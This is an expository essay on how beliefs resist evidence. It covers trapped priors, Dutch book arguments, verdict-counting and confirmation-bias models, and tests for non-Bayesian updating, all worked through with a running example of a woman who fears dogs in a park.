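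For example, suppose a newsletter would report that the park's dogs are safe in 60% of weeks if they are safe, and in 20% if they are not. A second newsletter seldom mentions dogs and would print the report in 6% and 2% of weeks. Either report triples the odds that the dogs are safe, so a reader who starts at 50% and trusts both newsletters should reach 75% after reading either one. Now suppose she thinks each newsletter has a 10% chance of being controlled by a dog owner who would print the report every week, whether or not it is true. The first newsletter's report then raises her estimate to 70%, and the second's raises it to only 57%. The second report makes her more suspicious because an honest newsletter that seldom mentions dogs would rarely print it, and her confidence that no dog owner controls that newsletter falls from 90% to 26%.

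An observer who knew only the published rates would call her updating faulty, though she has applied Bayes' rule correctly. Noor and Yang point out that the prominent models of non-Bayesian updating satisfy homogeneity, meaning that the response does not depend on how rare the signal was. A response that does depend on rarity therefore suggests distrust of the source rather than a faulty updating rule. Such distrust may be common. Noor and Yang cite an experiment by Hu (2026) in which 95% of subjects behaved as if they were not completely confident in the information source.

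The result does not cover a person whose beliefs never change, whatever the source, because the fifth axiom excludes this extreme case of a trapped prior.

### The betting argument

The philosopher David Lewis defended Bayesian updating with an argument about betting losses. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti had proved that people whose probabilities break the rules of probability will accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. Lewis extended this to changes of belief. According to *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016), he proved that anyone who follows an updating rule other than Bayes' is open to such a loss in certain natural situations. In *Why conditionalize?* (2010), Lewis recalls writing the argument as a course handout in 1972. Paul Teller published it first, with Lewis's permission.

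A different neighbour is 50% sure that the park's dogs are dangerous. An inspector will issue a safety certificate with probability 0.2 if they are dangerous and 0.8 if they are safe, so the overall chance of a certificate is 50%. If the certificate arrives, Bayes' rule gives a probability of danger of 0.1 ÷ 0.5 = 0.2, but the neighbour's own rule is to stay at 0.5.

A bookmaker who knows this offers her three bets, each fair by her own probabilities at the time.

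- Before the inspection, she sells a ticket for 20p. It pays the bookmaker £1 if the dogs are dangerous, and both sides call off the sale if no certificate arrives.
- Also before the inspection, she pays 15p for a ticket that pays her 30p if the certificate arrives.
- If the certificate arrives, she pays 50p for a ticket that pays her £1 if the dogs are dangerous.

| Her gain or loss | Certificate, dogs dangerous | Certificate, dogs safe | No certificate |
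|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket she sells | −£0.80 | +£0.20 | £0 |
| Side bet on the certificate | +£0.15 | +£0.15 | −£0.15 |
| Ticket she buys later | +£0.50 | −£0.50 | not offered |
| Total | −£0.15 | −£0.15 | −£0.15 |

In effect, she sells at 20p and buys back at 50p. The side bet spreads that 30p loss over the cases with and without a certificate. In general, the sure loss per £1 ticket is the gap between her posterior and the Bayesian one, multiplied by the probability of the evidence. If her posterior were too low, the bookmaker would buy where he now sells.

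One of several objections from philosophers is that the bookmaker has to know the neighbour's rule in advance. *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency* accepts that the trick doesn't work on someone who arrives at a new belief without following an announced rule. This may excuse the neighbour, but it is less help to a designer, who has to specify in advance how the neighbour's beliefs will change.

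Another objection is that the argument proves too much. The same kind of bets support a principle called Reflection, which requires people to adopt now whatever beliefs they expect to hold later. *Diachronic Rationality* (Maher, 1992) considers a person who expects to feel sure, after ten drinks, that she can drive safely. Under Reflection, she should already believe that she will be able to drive safely after ten drinks. *Diachronic Dutch book arguments* examines Rachael Briggs's test for separating good arguments of this form from bad ones, and rejects it because it sets too strict a standard of coherence.

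Lewis's theorem also assumes that the different things a person might learn are incompatible with one another, as Gallow explains in *Diachronic Dutch Books & Evidential Import*. A person who might learn either "the dog was quiet" or "the dog was on a lead" breaks this condition, because both could be true. When the condition fails, people who do not follow Bayes' rule can be safe from a sure loss, and people who do follow it can be exposed to one.

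Finally, the argument assumes a link between how strongly people believe something and the odds at which they will bet on it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* notes. That link fails if £1 is worth more to the neighbour when dogs are dangerous.

The derivation from plans needs no bookmaker, so it avoids most of these difficulties. Perhaps the woman has no duty to care this morning about a plan she made a year ago, but a designer who uses the pair as a description does not need her to have that duty. If she departs from the plan, a single prior and utility function do not describe her, whether or not she is being irrational.

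### Three readings of 200 quiet dogs

Under the original numbers, crossing is 3.9 units of utility better than the detour after 200 quiet dogs. The woman's refusal to cross has at least three possible explanations.

Her prior may have been far stronger than 90%. Meeting two hundred quiet dogs multiplies her odds that dogs are dangerous by about 5 × 10⁻²⁰, so to still prefer the detour, she must have started with odds of at least 4.8 × 10¹⁸ to 1. Eight childhood bites that the assistant never heard about could explain odds that extreme, because bites are powerful evidence at these rates. They would turn odds of 9 to 1 into 2.3 × 10¹⁹ to 1. A Bayesian with that history would now be 54% sure that dogs are dangerous, and would start crossing after eight more quiet meetings.

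Or she may know that dogs are safe but hate being near them, which the original utilities left out. If the dread of walking past a dog lowers her utility by more than 3.9 units, the detour is better even when a bite is almost impossible. This explanation needs a much smaller change to the numbers, since 3.9 units is only as bad for her as a 3.9% chance of a bite.

The remaining possibility is that the original numbers were right and she does not follow Bayes' rule. She might have stayed at 90% throughout, or she might be learning very slowly. If each quiet dog has less than about 8% of its proper effect on the logarithm of her odds, 200 of them are not enough to persuade her to cross the park. The claim that she has a trapped prior is also a claim about how she updates, although the name suggests a fault in the prior. Unless she is completely certain, a strong prior does not stop Bayes' rule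 from changing her belief, because each quiet dog multiplies her odds by the same 0.801 however high they are.

All three accounts fit every detour she has taken, but they give a helper different instructions.

| Account of the detour | Her probability that dogs are dangerous | What the helper should do tomorrow | Effect of more quiet meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight earlier bites, Bayesian updating | 54% | keep her on the detour | she crosses after eight more |
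| Dread costing 5 units, Bayesian updating | practically zero | keep her on the detour | none |
| Original numbers, no updating | 90% | send her through the park if the original pair is the objective | none |

The helper's other suggestions would differ too. If the council required muzzles that ruled out bites, a woman who feared only bites would cross the park, whether her problem was the prior or the updating rule. A woman with 5 units of dread would not, because she would still dread a muzzled dog. The helper should look for an hour when the park is empty for her to cross.

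The bite rates could also be wrong. If all 200 dogs were on leads and the dogs in the park run free, she may think the quiet meetings are no evidence about the park. Under Bayes' rule, she should then stay at 90%. This is a variant of the account in which the prior is at fault, since the bite rates are part of the prior.

### What "the representation breaks" can mean

The claim that a trapped prior "breaks the representation" of a person's preferences as a probability and a utility function can mean several things, with different consequences for a specification.

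It may mean that no single pair fits the woman's whole history. Her walks alone cannot establish this, as the accounts above show. But suppose that on the first morning she strictly preferred a plan to cross after 17 quiet dogs, and when the time came she strictly preferred the detour. As long as she had thought 17 quiet dogs possible, no prior, bite rates or utilities will fit both preferences. The derivation did not depend on their values, and it works even if her utilities vary with the state, so raising a state's probability and shrinking its utilities cannot reconcile the two preferences.

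Such a conflict shows that something other than Bayesian learning changed her ranking, but it does not prove that her beliefs are at fault. She may have developed a dread of dogs during the year, so that her utilities changed while her beliefs updated properly. Finding the cause takes further evidence.

A weaker claim is that a different pair fits at each moment. If the woman is always 90% sure that dogs are dangerous, her choices on any given morning may satisfy all of Savage's axioms. An assistant given that morning's pair can predict her walk and her bets that day. To predict her later choices, it also needs a rule for how her beliefs change, which the designer has to specify separately. Noor and Yang describe a model by Ortoleva (2012) in which a person uses Bayes' rule for ordinary evidence but reconsiders her prior after something she had thought sufficiently unlikely. One pair might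 then describe her for years and stop fitting after a surprise.

A designer can also contrive a prior to fit the past, which preserves the pair in name only. Zambrano shows in *Testable implications of subjective expected utility theory* that how much the theory predicts depends critically on what the analyst knows about the person's problem. An analyst who sees only her actions, and knows nothing about her payoffs or beliefs, can use the theory to explain any sequence of actions.

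Changes of belief are nearly as easy to explain away. Noor and Yang cite a 2016 result by Shmaya and Yariv, which implies that a designer can treat a person as Bayesian whenever her prior is a weighted average of her possible posteriors, with some weight on each. Suppose a quiet dog raises the woman's probability of danger from 90% to 95%, and a bite lowers it to 80%. Bayes' rule produces these seemingly backward changes if she believes that dangerous dogs bite in 30% of meetings and safe dogs in 67%, though nobody thinks that about dogs. Noor and Yang therefore ask for a plausible story about why a person would hold the likelihoods that an analyst attributes to her.

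A contributor to the online discussion *I'm no longer sure that I buy dutch book arguments and this* argues that utility functions were originally meant to describe preferences compactly. A prior that needs a new adjustment for every surprising choice is no shorter than a list of the choices. But compactness is not enough either. A designer could say that the woman sees every dog as an 18% risk, whatever earlier dogs have done. That prior is simple, is consistent with Bayes' rule, and fits all 200 detours. It also implies that if ten dogs in a row bit her, she would still put the risk from the next one at 18%.

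## Recognising the ways beliefs resist evidence

A belief can resist evidence even when the person's updating rule is sound. Kim, Park and Young (2020) revisit cases that psychologists have usually attributed to bias, and separate those that are compatible with rational updating from those that are not. A designer needs the same distinction. In the compatible cases, a probability model and a utility function can still describe the person, as long as the prior is detailed enough. In the other cases, the designer also has to describe the fault in the person's updating.

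### Alexander's theory of trapped priors

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander described the theory of trapped priors in a 2021 essay, drawing on work by the psychologist Omer Van den Bergh and colleagues. In Alexander's account, the brain mixes raw experience with context, including expectations, and people are conscious only of the mixture. White wine dyed red tastes like red wine to many people, who don't notice that the color has affected the taste. Similarly, someone who expects dogs to be terrifying finds a calm dog terrifying, and takes the terror as new evidence that dogs are terrifying.

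Fear can make this worse. When an experience is too painful, the brain may let through less of the raw experience, so that perception comes almost entirely from expectation. But Alexander thinks that emotion is not essential, and that an unfeeling program for assessing threats could become trapped in the same way.

Suppose the woman expects a dog to score 9 out of 10 for scariness. The dog she meets deserves a 1, but her perception gives 95% of the weight to her expectation, so she experiences an 8.6. If she then moves her expectation halfway towards what she experienced, she will expect an 8.8 next time. After 28 such dogs, she expects less than a 5. If fear cuts the weight on raw experience from 5% to 0.5%, it takes 277 dogs, so her belief changes slowly but is not trapped.

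Alexander concedes that under most reasonable weightings, a friendly dog should seem slightly less scary than the person expected, and that meeting enough friendly dogs should end the fear. He admits he doesn't know why this doesn't happen in real life, and suggests that trapped priors are probably trapped only relative to the amount of evidence an ordinary person encounters.

The theory therefore needs another fault, and one reader of the essay suggested rounding. If the woman can only store whole numbers, she rounds her 8.6 back up to 9 and learns nothing.

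Another possible explanation is that she counts her prior twice. In the original example, her odds that dogs are dangerous are 9 to 1, and a quiet dog should lower them to 7.2 to 1. Suppose she mistakes this conclusion for the evidence and multiplies her prior odds by 7.2. She arrives at 65 to 1, so a quiet dog has raised her probability from 90% to 98.5%. With this fault, each quiet dog makes her more afraid if she starts above about 56%, and less afraid if she starts below that.

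No combination of a probability model and a utility function can describe this way of learning. A bite would also raise her probability, so it rises whatever the dog does. But a prior must be an average of the possible posteriors, so they cannot all be higher than it.

Someone whose senses give her little information can still follow Bayes' rule. If she meets dogs in thick fog, she learns little from each one, and a probability model and utility function can describe her if the model's prior accounts for the fog. She violates the rule when she treats behaviour that her expectations filled in as something the dog did.

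### Counting verdicts

Another reader proposed a more specific fault. Suppose a man has judged 99 of the last 100 dogs he met to be dangerous, and so thinks the next one is 99% likely to be dangerous. The next dog wags its tail. He correctly updates on this and concludes that the dog is 95% likely to be dangerous. He runs away, which is sensible given that probability.

He makes his mistake when he updates his record. He should add 0.95 of a dangerous dog, which would lower his estimate slightly to 99.95 ÷ 101, or 98.96%. But he acted on the label "dangerous", so he adds a whole dangerous dog, which raises his estimate slightly to 100 ÷ 101, or 99.01%. After 200 calm dogs, his estimate would be 99.7%.

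The phrase "dogs are dangerous" can mean two things here, the probability that this dog is dangerous or the share of all dogs that are. The man may use the share to judge the dog, but he must not count that judgement as a new observation of the share. His habit also prevents him from correcting himself later, because he remembers only his verdicts. If he had remembered the wagging tails, he could decide, after meeting many friendly dogs, that the early ones had probably been friendly too.

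In *First Impressions Matter*, Rabin and Schrag (1999) describe a teacher who makes the same error. The teacher can reasonably let a pupil's earlier work influence the grade for an unclear answer, but is wrong to then treat that grade as further evidence of the pupil's ability. They also retell the philosopher Karl Popper's story of describing a case to the psychologist Alfred Adler, who immediately explained it by his own theory without having seen the child. When Popper asked how he could be so sure, Adler cited his "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that Adler would presumably now count this case too, making his experience "thousand-and-one-fold".

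No pair of probability model and utility function can describe the man who counts verdicts over a whole history. As long as no dog is friendly enough to bring his judgement below 50%, every dog raises his estimate, as it does for the woman who counts her prior twice. The designer would also have to specify the man's counting rule.

### Misreading evidence, and remembering it wrongly

Rabin and Schrag also give a formal model of confirmation bias. A person starts out undecided between two hypotheses and receives a series of signals. Each signal points to the true hypothesis with probability θ, which is above one half. Once she leans towards a hypothesis, she misreads each contrary signal as a supporting one with probability q. She reads supporting signals correctly, does not know that she misreads any signals, and applies Bayes' rule to the signals she thinks she saw.

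Suppose she leans the wrong way. The probability that the next signal seems to support her is

(1 − θ) + qθ

The first term covers signals that really are misleading, and the second covers accurate signals that she misreads. If the total is above one half, she is more likely to see support for her mistake than evidence against it, and she may never recover. This happens when

q > 1 − 1 ÷ (2θ)

With signals that are 75% reliable, the threshold for q is one third. If she misreads half of all contrary signals, she sees support for her mistake 62.5% of the time and has a 13% chance of becoming certain of the wrong hypothesis, despite an unlimited supply of evidence. If the signals are only 60% reliable, the chance rises to 34%. Weak evidence, such as a quiet dog, makes this error more likely.

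Occasional misreadings could be enough to keep the woman in the park afraid of dogs. Alexander describes phobic patients who mistake a joyful pounce for a vicious lunge. If she reads 23 quiet dogs correctly but counts the 24th as if it had bitten her, her odds that dogs are dangerous end up about a fifth higher than they began.

Discounting such a person's confidence a little is not always enough. Suppose the signals are 75% reliable, she misreads 95% of contrary ones, and she thinks she has seen four signals for her hypothesis and three against. She is then 75% sure of it. An observer who knew of her bias, but not the order of the signals, should think it only 39% likely, because several of the four may be misreadings, while the three she read as contrary are probably genuine.

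Fryer, Harms and Jackson (2017), in *Updating Beliefs when Evidence is Open to Interpretation*, explain resistance to evidence as a problem of memory. In their model, some signals are ambiguous, such as a dog running straight at someone. People interpret such a signal using their current belief and then remember only the interpretation.

In their example, two people start at 75% and 25% for hypothesis A, and a clear signal is right two times in three. Both see the same sequence of three clear signals for A, one for B, and three ambiguous ones. The ambiguous signals are equally common under either hypothesis, so they should not change either person's belief, and the clear ones should raise their beliefs in A to 92% and 57%. Instead, they end up at 99% and 14%.

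People have a reason to interpret signals this way. Someone who must decide at once whether to run has to settle on an interpretation, and Fryer and colleagues show that choosing the more likely one is close to optimal for a person who cares mainly about the immediate decision. The harm comes when people remember their interpretation instead of the event.

A second version of their model may help explain Alexander's puzzle of why fear does not wear away. Beliefs and signals are now points on a scale, and people pull each signal towards their current belief before averaging it in. Suppose again that the woman expects a 9 for scariness and every dog deserves a 1, and that she initially gives her expectation the same weight as one dog. A Bayesian would expect a 5 after one dog and a 3.7 after two, and would approach 1 after many more. The woman in the model expects a 7 after one dog and a 6.3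 after two, but she never gets below 5, however many dogs she meets.

Her belief moves in the right direction with each dog but never gets more than halfway, because each new dog counts for less as she grows more confident. A Bayesian closes half of the remaining gap after the first dog, a third after the second and a quarter after the third, and eventually covers the whole distance. If she first pulls each signal towards her existing belief, those fractions are squared, to a quarter, a ninth and a sixteenth, and she covers only half the distance. In the earlier calculation, where 28 dogs brought her below 5, she gave every dog the same weight. So whether her belief stalls permanently or only changes slowly may depend on whether her confidence keeps growing.

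In both models, the person applies Bayes' rule to events as she perceived or remembered them, so a probability model and utility function would predict her choices for anyone who knew those perceptions or memories. An assistant with a camera knows only what happened, and her updating looks faulty against that record. To predict her choices, the designer must also model how often she misreads events. The pair is also a doubtful objective for the assistant, because she would probably reject some of her evidence if she saw the recording.

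### Beliefs that are pleasant or useful

People may also hold a belief because they like it. The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum argues that the principles by which people acquire and change beliefs seem to maintain a "psychological immune system" rather than approximate Bayesian reasoning. Economists have built theories in which beliefs respond to what is at stake. *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (Qiao, 2026) summarises one by Brunnermeier and Parker, in which people enjoy looking forward to good things, and the best belief for them balances that enjoyment against the worse decisions that optimism causes.

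Qiao's experiment shows how stakes can affect beliefs. Participants saw a ball drawn from one of two urns and reported how likely it was that the computer had picked urn X. They did not know which of two sets of urns was in use, and the same colour could be different evidence about X in each set. More than 60% of participants averaged over the two sets, as Bayes' rule requires, while about 17% relied on the set that best fitted the ball. In some rounds participants earned more if the computer had picked X, though this was no evidence that it had. The higher payment raised the reported probability of X by 8.4 percentage points among those who relied on the best fit, and by only 0.5 among those who averaged.

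A probability model plus a utility function cannot describe someone whose beliefs depend on the stakes, because only evidence can change the probabilities in such a model. If a designer measures that person's prior under one set of payoffs, it will be wrong under another, even though the person has seen no new evidence.

The woman's fear of dogs is unpleasant but might be useful. One of Alexander's readers argued that people have more to lose by wrongly thinking something safe than by wrongly thinking it dangerous, so they may do well to demand extra evidence of safety. Her utilities already account for this, because she avoids the park whenever the chance of a bite is above 4%. If she also inflates that chance, she counts the harm of a bite twice. That could still help her if she tends to act rashly, which was part of the reader's argument.

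### Certainty and missing hypotheses

A prior of exactly 0 or 1 stops all learning without breaking Bayes' rule, because zero times anything is zero. If the woman is certain that dogs bite in 20% of meetings, she will see 200 meetings without a bite as an extraordinary run of luck and still put the risk from the next dog at 20%. A probability model plus a utility function can still describe her, and it correctly predicts that she will always take the detour.

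How she became certain matters. Some readers of Alexander's essay suggested that brains store probabilities coarsely, so that "90% sure" soon becomes "sure". A person who rounds up like this breaks Bayes' rule when she rounds, but follows it from then on. A probability model plus a utility function can therefore fit her later choices, but not her whole history.

A similar problem arises if she never considers the true hypothesis. Suppose dogs bite in 0.1% of meetings, but she considers only two rates, 20% and 10%, and starts out 90% sure of 20%. After 200 meetings without a bite, she is almost certain the rate is 10%. Even at that rate, crossing the park is worth 0 to her and the detour is worth 6, so she still never crosses.

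As long as her list of hypotheses stays fixed, this is ordinary Bayesian updating with a prior of zero on the truth, and the same pair of probability model and utility function still describes her. Adding a hypothesis to the list breaks Bayes' rule, which never allows a probability to rise from zero. One reader suggested that people can consider only a few hypotheses at a time and look for new ones when the current ones explain things badly enough. On this view, someone with a phobia doesn't seriously consider that dogs are safe until well into treatment. When she does, the probability of that hypothesis rises from zero, and the designer needs a new pair.

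A designer could therefore mistake her long resistance to the evidence for faulty updating and her recovery for correct updating, when she departs from Bayes' rule only in recovering.

### Evidence that never arrives

If the woman meets dogs only in the park and plans only one walk ahead, she takes the detour, meets no dogs, and stays at 90% for life because she gets no new evidence to update on. A probability model plus a utility function can still describe her, and it predicts her avoidance.

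That is not true if she plans far ahead. Suppose her plan is to cross every morning until the first bite and take the detour from then on. If dogs are dangerous, she can expect about five crossings before she stops, each 16 units worse than the detour on average. If they are safe, each crossing is 3.9 units better. At her odds of 9 to 1 that dogs are dangerous, this plan beats permanent avoidance once she has about 205 walks ahead of her, which is less than a year of walking to work. If she cares as much about next year's walks as about today's and still avoids the park, the original numbers do not describe her.

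People can also avoid evidence by not paying attention to it. Rabin and Schrag note that someone with a strong belief may stop attending to new information, whether or not it supports the belief. This is consistent with Bayesian updating, and it makes sense if attention takes effort. An assistant's log might list 200 quiet dogs when the woman looked closely at three of them. But if she unknowingly overlooks only the evidence against her belief, Rabin and Schrag expect the same kinds of error as from misreading evidence, so this case counts as a fault.

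### Distrust and excuses

In an earlier blog post, *Confirmation Bias As Misfire Of Normal Bayesian Reasoning* (2020), Alexander doubted that confirmation bias could be separated from normal reasoning. If a friend in Berkeley says she saw a coyote outside her house, Alexander believes her, because coyotes live in the nearby hills. If she says she saw a polar bear, he assumes she is lying, mistaken or hallucinating. Bayes' rule supports his greater scepticism about the bear, even though trusting the same person only when she confirms what he already thinks looks like bias.

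E. T. Jaynes made a related argument in a textbook passage that the blog post *converging and diverging views* (2009) reproduces. People usually receive someone's claim that something is a fact, and what they should conclude depends on how far they trust the source. Two people who follow Bayes' rule can therefore hear the same news and end up disagreeing more than before.

For example, a listener thinks it is 5% likely that no dog in the park has ever bitten anyone, and 50% likely that the park's warden is honest. The warden then tells her that no dog there has ever bitten anyone. An honest warden would say this only if it were true, while a dishonest one would say it either way.

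| Possibility | Before the warden speaks | Does the warden make the claim? | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest warden, claim true | 2.5% | yes | 4.8% |
| Honest warden, claim false | 47.5% | no | 0% |
| Dishonest warden, claim true | 2.5% | yes | 4.8% |
| Dishonest warden, claim false | 47.5% | yes | 90.5% |

Her probability for the claim rises from 5% to 9.5%, while her trust in the warden falls from 50% to 4.8%. If the warden repeats the claim every day for a year, neither figure changes again. The warden is certain to repeat it under all three remaining possibilities, so the repetition doesn't favour any of them.

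Whether a claim raises or lowers the listener's belief in it depends on whether she thinks the source is more likely to make the claim when it is true or when it is false. Jaynes goes too far in holding that a claim has the opposite effect to the one intended if deception seemed more likely beforehand than the claim did. The listener put deception at 50% and the claim at 5%, yet her belief rises. A commenter on the blog post goes too far the other way, objecting that a claim should never lower anyone's belief in it, because even a deceitful opponent is slightly more likely to make the claim if it is true. But if a dishonest warden makes the claim only when it is false, and the listener thinks there is a 40% chance the warden is honest, her probability for the claim falls from 5% to 3.4%.

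A probability model plus a utility function can still describe a person who distrusts a source, provided the model's states include whether the source is honest. If the designer leaves that out, her lack of response to a year of daily claims from that source can look like a trapped prior.

People can also explain away evidence that isn't someone's claim, such as a dog staying quiet. *How to never be wrong* (Gershman, 2018) shows how this can be rational. Testing a belief requires further assumptions, and when a prediction fails, those assumptions may be wrong rather than the belief. When the orbit of Uranus didn't match predictions from Newton's theory, astronomers kept the theory, supposed that there was another planet, and found Neptune. One of them, Le Verrier, also proposed an unseen planet to explain Mercury's orbit, and he believed in it until he died, although it does not exist.

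Let h be the woman's belief that dogs are dangerous, and let a be her assumption that a dangerous dog would have attacked her. A quiet dog shows that h and a cannot both be true. If that is all it shows, then

probability of h afterwards = P(h) × (1 − P(a|h)) ÷ (1 − P(a|h) × P(h))

where P(h) is the prior probability of h, and P(a|h) is the probability of a if h is true. Suppose she is 90% sure of h. If P(a|h) is also 90%, one quiet dog brings h down to 47%. If P(a|h) is 10%, because she thinks the owners keep dangerous dogs on tight leads, h falls only to 89%. Gershman notes that the central belief always falls after such evidence. But if the leads explain every quiet dog, the woman gives up her assumption after the first one, and the rest leave her at 89%. The pair survives here as well, provided that the designer includes the leads.

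### Does a trapped prior need a wall in the mind?

In the comments on Alexander's essay, one critic accepted that people get stuck but doubted that a strong prior could be the cause, because under correct updating a prior never changes the direction evidence points. Alexander had written that how the person combines prior and experience might be "just a little off", but the critic could not see what small error would trap someone. The critic guessed that a phobia instead involves actively shutting part of the mind off from the evidence, and that a process that didn't do this would not get stuck.

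Another reader suggested in reply that people consider only a few hypotheses at a time. The critic agreed that an algorithm could work like that, but doubted that it fully explained how people get stuck. After a long, quiet camping trip, the critic found it easier to notice other ways of seeing things, which a short list of hypotheses would not explain. The critic had the impression that an unfamiliar hypothesis is sometimes too frightening to recognise as a possibility.

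The arithmetic shows that counting verdicts, or counting the prior twice, can trap a belief without any part of the mind being shut off. It does not establish whether phobias work this way, and one person's experience of camping is slight evidence either way.

The answer matters for a specification, because someone with a divided mind might have two priors at once. Alexander describes patients who say they know deep down that dogs won't hurt them, but that they will panic and be miserable near one. A simpler explanation than a divided mind is that such a patient expects to panic near dogs and does, so each meeting confirms her expectation. A single pair can then describe her if its outcomes include the panic. But if one part of her mind decides her bets and another decides her route to work, a pair fitted to her bets will not predict her route, even on the same morning.

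## Testing whether a person's beliefs resist evidence

Two statistical tests can reveal faulty updating using only the probabilities a person reports over time, so a researcher does not have to judge how much each piece of evidence should have changed that person's beliefs. But each test misses some faults, and a belief that never changes passes both.

### Comparing the prior with the average posterior

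A Bayesian's prior is the average of her possible posteriors, each weighted by how likely she thinks it is. She can therefore expect news to change her mind, but not to move it in a particular direction on average. If she expected, on balance, to be less afraid of dogs next week, she would already have reason to be less afraid today.

The neighbour is waiting for the park inspector, whose verdict is right 80% of the time. By Bayes' rule, her probability of danger should go from 50% to 20% if he issues a safety certificate and to 80% if he doesn't. She thinks the two outcomes are equally likely, so the average of her possible updated probabilities is 50%, which matches her current one.

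*Martingale Score* (2025) turns this into a regression that relates each change in belief to the belief before it, and applies it to the reasoning of language models. Under Bayes' rule the slope is zero. A positive slope means that high initial beliefs tended to rise and low ones tended to fall. The same calculation works for people, but reporting errors distort it. Someone who accidentally reports too high a number the first time will probably report a lower one the next time, which lowers the slope and can hide real entrenchment.

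Reporting errors also complicate Qiao's experiment with balls and urns. In one problem the two urns were equally likely at the start, so a participant's probability for urn X should have ended above 50% after one colour of ball and below 50% after the other. About half of the 120 participants who saw both colours broke this rule. But the correct answers were about 49% and 51%, and participants who saw the same problem and colour twice gave answers that differed by 9 points on average. With errors this large, answers scattered at random around the correct ones would also break the rule about half the time.

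The test also assumes that the person's prior matches the frequency of each outcome in the cases the researcher collects. The woman who starts out 90% sure that dogs are dangerous, and lives in a town of harmless dogs, becomes less sure after every meeting. Her average posterior is well below her prior, although she follows Bayes' rule exactly. A researcher who studied only her town might mistake her inaccurate prior for a faulty updating rule.

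### Comparing movement with uncertainty

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, derive a second test from the same fact. On average, a Bayesian's beliefs should move only as much as her uncertainty falls. They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in her belief, and uncertainty as p × (1 − p), where p is the probability she assigns. Uncertainty is therefore highest at 50% and zero when she is sure.

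The neighbour's probability will move by 0.3 whatever the inspector decides, so her expected movement is 0.3² = 0.09. Her uncertainty will fall by the same amount, from 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16.

The two sides match because, for any single change of belief,

movement − fall in uncertainty = (2 × old belief − 1) × (old belief − new belief)

The first factor is fixed before the news arrives. The second averages zero if the prior equals the average posterior, so the product also averages zero. But if the old belief is 50%, the first factor is zero and the two sides match whatever the person does next, so the test can't detect a faulty rule. The neighbour's rule of staying at 50% even after a certificate passes the test, although it cost her 15p at the bookmaker's. A rule of jumping to 75% whatever the inspector decided would also pass.

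Augenblick and Rabin's own example starts with a belief of 20%, where the test can detect errors. If the neighbour thinks there is a 20% chance that the dogs are dangerous, and the inspector is still right 80% of the time, the inspector will withhold the certificate with probability 0.32 and issue it with probability 0.68. The table compares five ways she might respond.

| How she updates | Belief if no certificate | Belief if certificate | Average posterior | Expected movement | Expected fall in uncertainty |
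|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 50% | 5.9% | 20% | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Counts her prior twice | 20% | 1.5% | 7.4% | 0.023 | 0.098 |
| Gives the verdict half its weight | 33% | 11% | 18.2% | 0.011 | 0.022 |
| Gives the verdict double weight | 80% | 1.5% | 26.6% | 0.138 | 0.098 |
| Ignores the verdict | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0 | 0 |

Someone who counts her prior twice grows confident while hardly changing her mind. Someone who gives the evidence half its weight also moves too little for the certainty she gains, while someone who overreacts moves too much. Too little movement is therefore some evidence of resistance, though total movement alone does not show which fault produced it.

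The last row is the most awkward for finding trapped priors. A person who ignores every verdict has the same beliefs as a Bayesian who never heard any. Augenblick and Rabin see some advantage in this, because a reasonable person can miss a piece of news. But it also means that the woman who stays at 90% through 200 quiet dogs passes the test.

A researcher can detect her error if the truth becomes known. The final jump from her last belief to certainty then counts as movement, and total movement should on average equal her initial uncertainty, which is 0.09 for a belief of 90%. If she turns out to be wrong, the final jump from 90% adds 0.81. That should happen in one case out of ten. If it happens in five, her 90% was unjustified, although this does not show whether her prior or her updating was at fault. The method works well for questions such as who will win an election, but is less useful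 for whether dogs in general are dangerous, because no single event answers that question.

The second test also needs a lot of data. Augenblick and Rabin suggest using it only when the movements in a dataset add up to at least 3. When the woman learns by Bayes' rule from 17 quiet dogs, her belief falls from 90% to 17%, but in such small steps that their squares add up to only 0.033. A dataset would need about 90 histories like hers to reach 3.

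A single record of steady beliefs also cannot prove that someone is resisting evidence. Augenblick and Rabin describe a politician who will win unless he makes a gaffe. An observer who starts at 50% and follows Bayes' rule becomes slightly more confident of a win each day without a gaffe, and may reach certainty with almost no measured movement. Large swings are easier to identify as violations of Bayes' rule. If a Bayesian starts at 50% and the question is eventually settled, the chance of accumulating movement above about 2.07 is less than 5%, and four swings between 10% and 90% exceed that threshold.

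Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 forecasters, who gave probabilities for nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The probabilities moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified. Random reporting errors also add movement, but only implausibly large errors could explain the excess. Forecasters who changed their probabilities a lot on one question tended to do so on others. On average, these people changed their minds too much, though the average doesn't rule out a minority who never did.

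### What people do with evidence in the laboratory

A laboratory experiment can go further, because the researcher sets the strength of the evidence and knows how much Bayes' rule implies beliefs should change. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, and saw the same pattern in betting and financial markets. A quiet dog is weak evidence, only about 1.25 times as likely if dogs are safe as if they are dangerous. If people treated dogs as they treat these signals, the woman would lose her fear faster than Bayes' rule implies. She would be more likely to update too slowly on strong evidence, such as the park's complete bite records.

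People can also lose a belief they had good reason to hold. *Fooling Yourself* (Albertazzi, Pin and colleagues, 2026) asked 379 participants in Siena to solve a simple problem over ten rounds, paying them for accurate probabilities. In one version, they read about thefts in a small town with two suspects. Each round brought a clue that named the real thief with probability 0.45, the other suspect with probability 0.30, and neither with probability 0.25. Participants knew these probabilities. A clue that named neither suspect was no evidence about who did it, so it should not have changed their beliefs.

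Participants who read the story nevertheless revised their beliefs after 76% of such clues, and often went to exactly 50%, as if they had learned nothing so far. These resets almost disappeared in a second version, where participants saw an explicit message that the round had brought no new information. A third version used coloured balls instead of a story, and its results fell between the other two. Albertazzi and colleagues then looked for the rule that best fitted each participant.

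| Version | Kept their belief after an empty clue | Reset to 50% after an empty clue | Jumped to 0% or 100% after each informative clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story with empty clues | 46.9% | 36.7% | 16.5% |
| Coloured balls | 65.5% | 21.6% | 13.0% |
| Story with "no information" messages | 83.0% | 8.9% | 8.1% |

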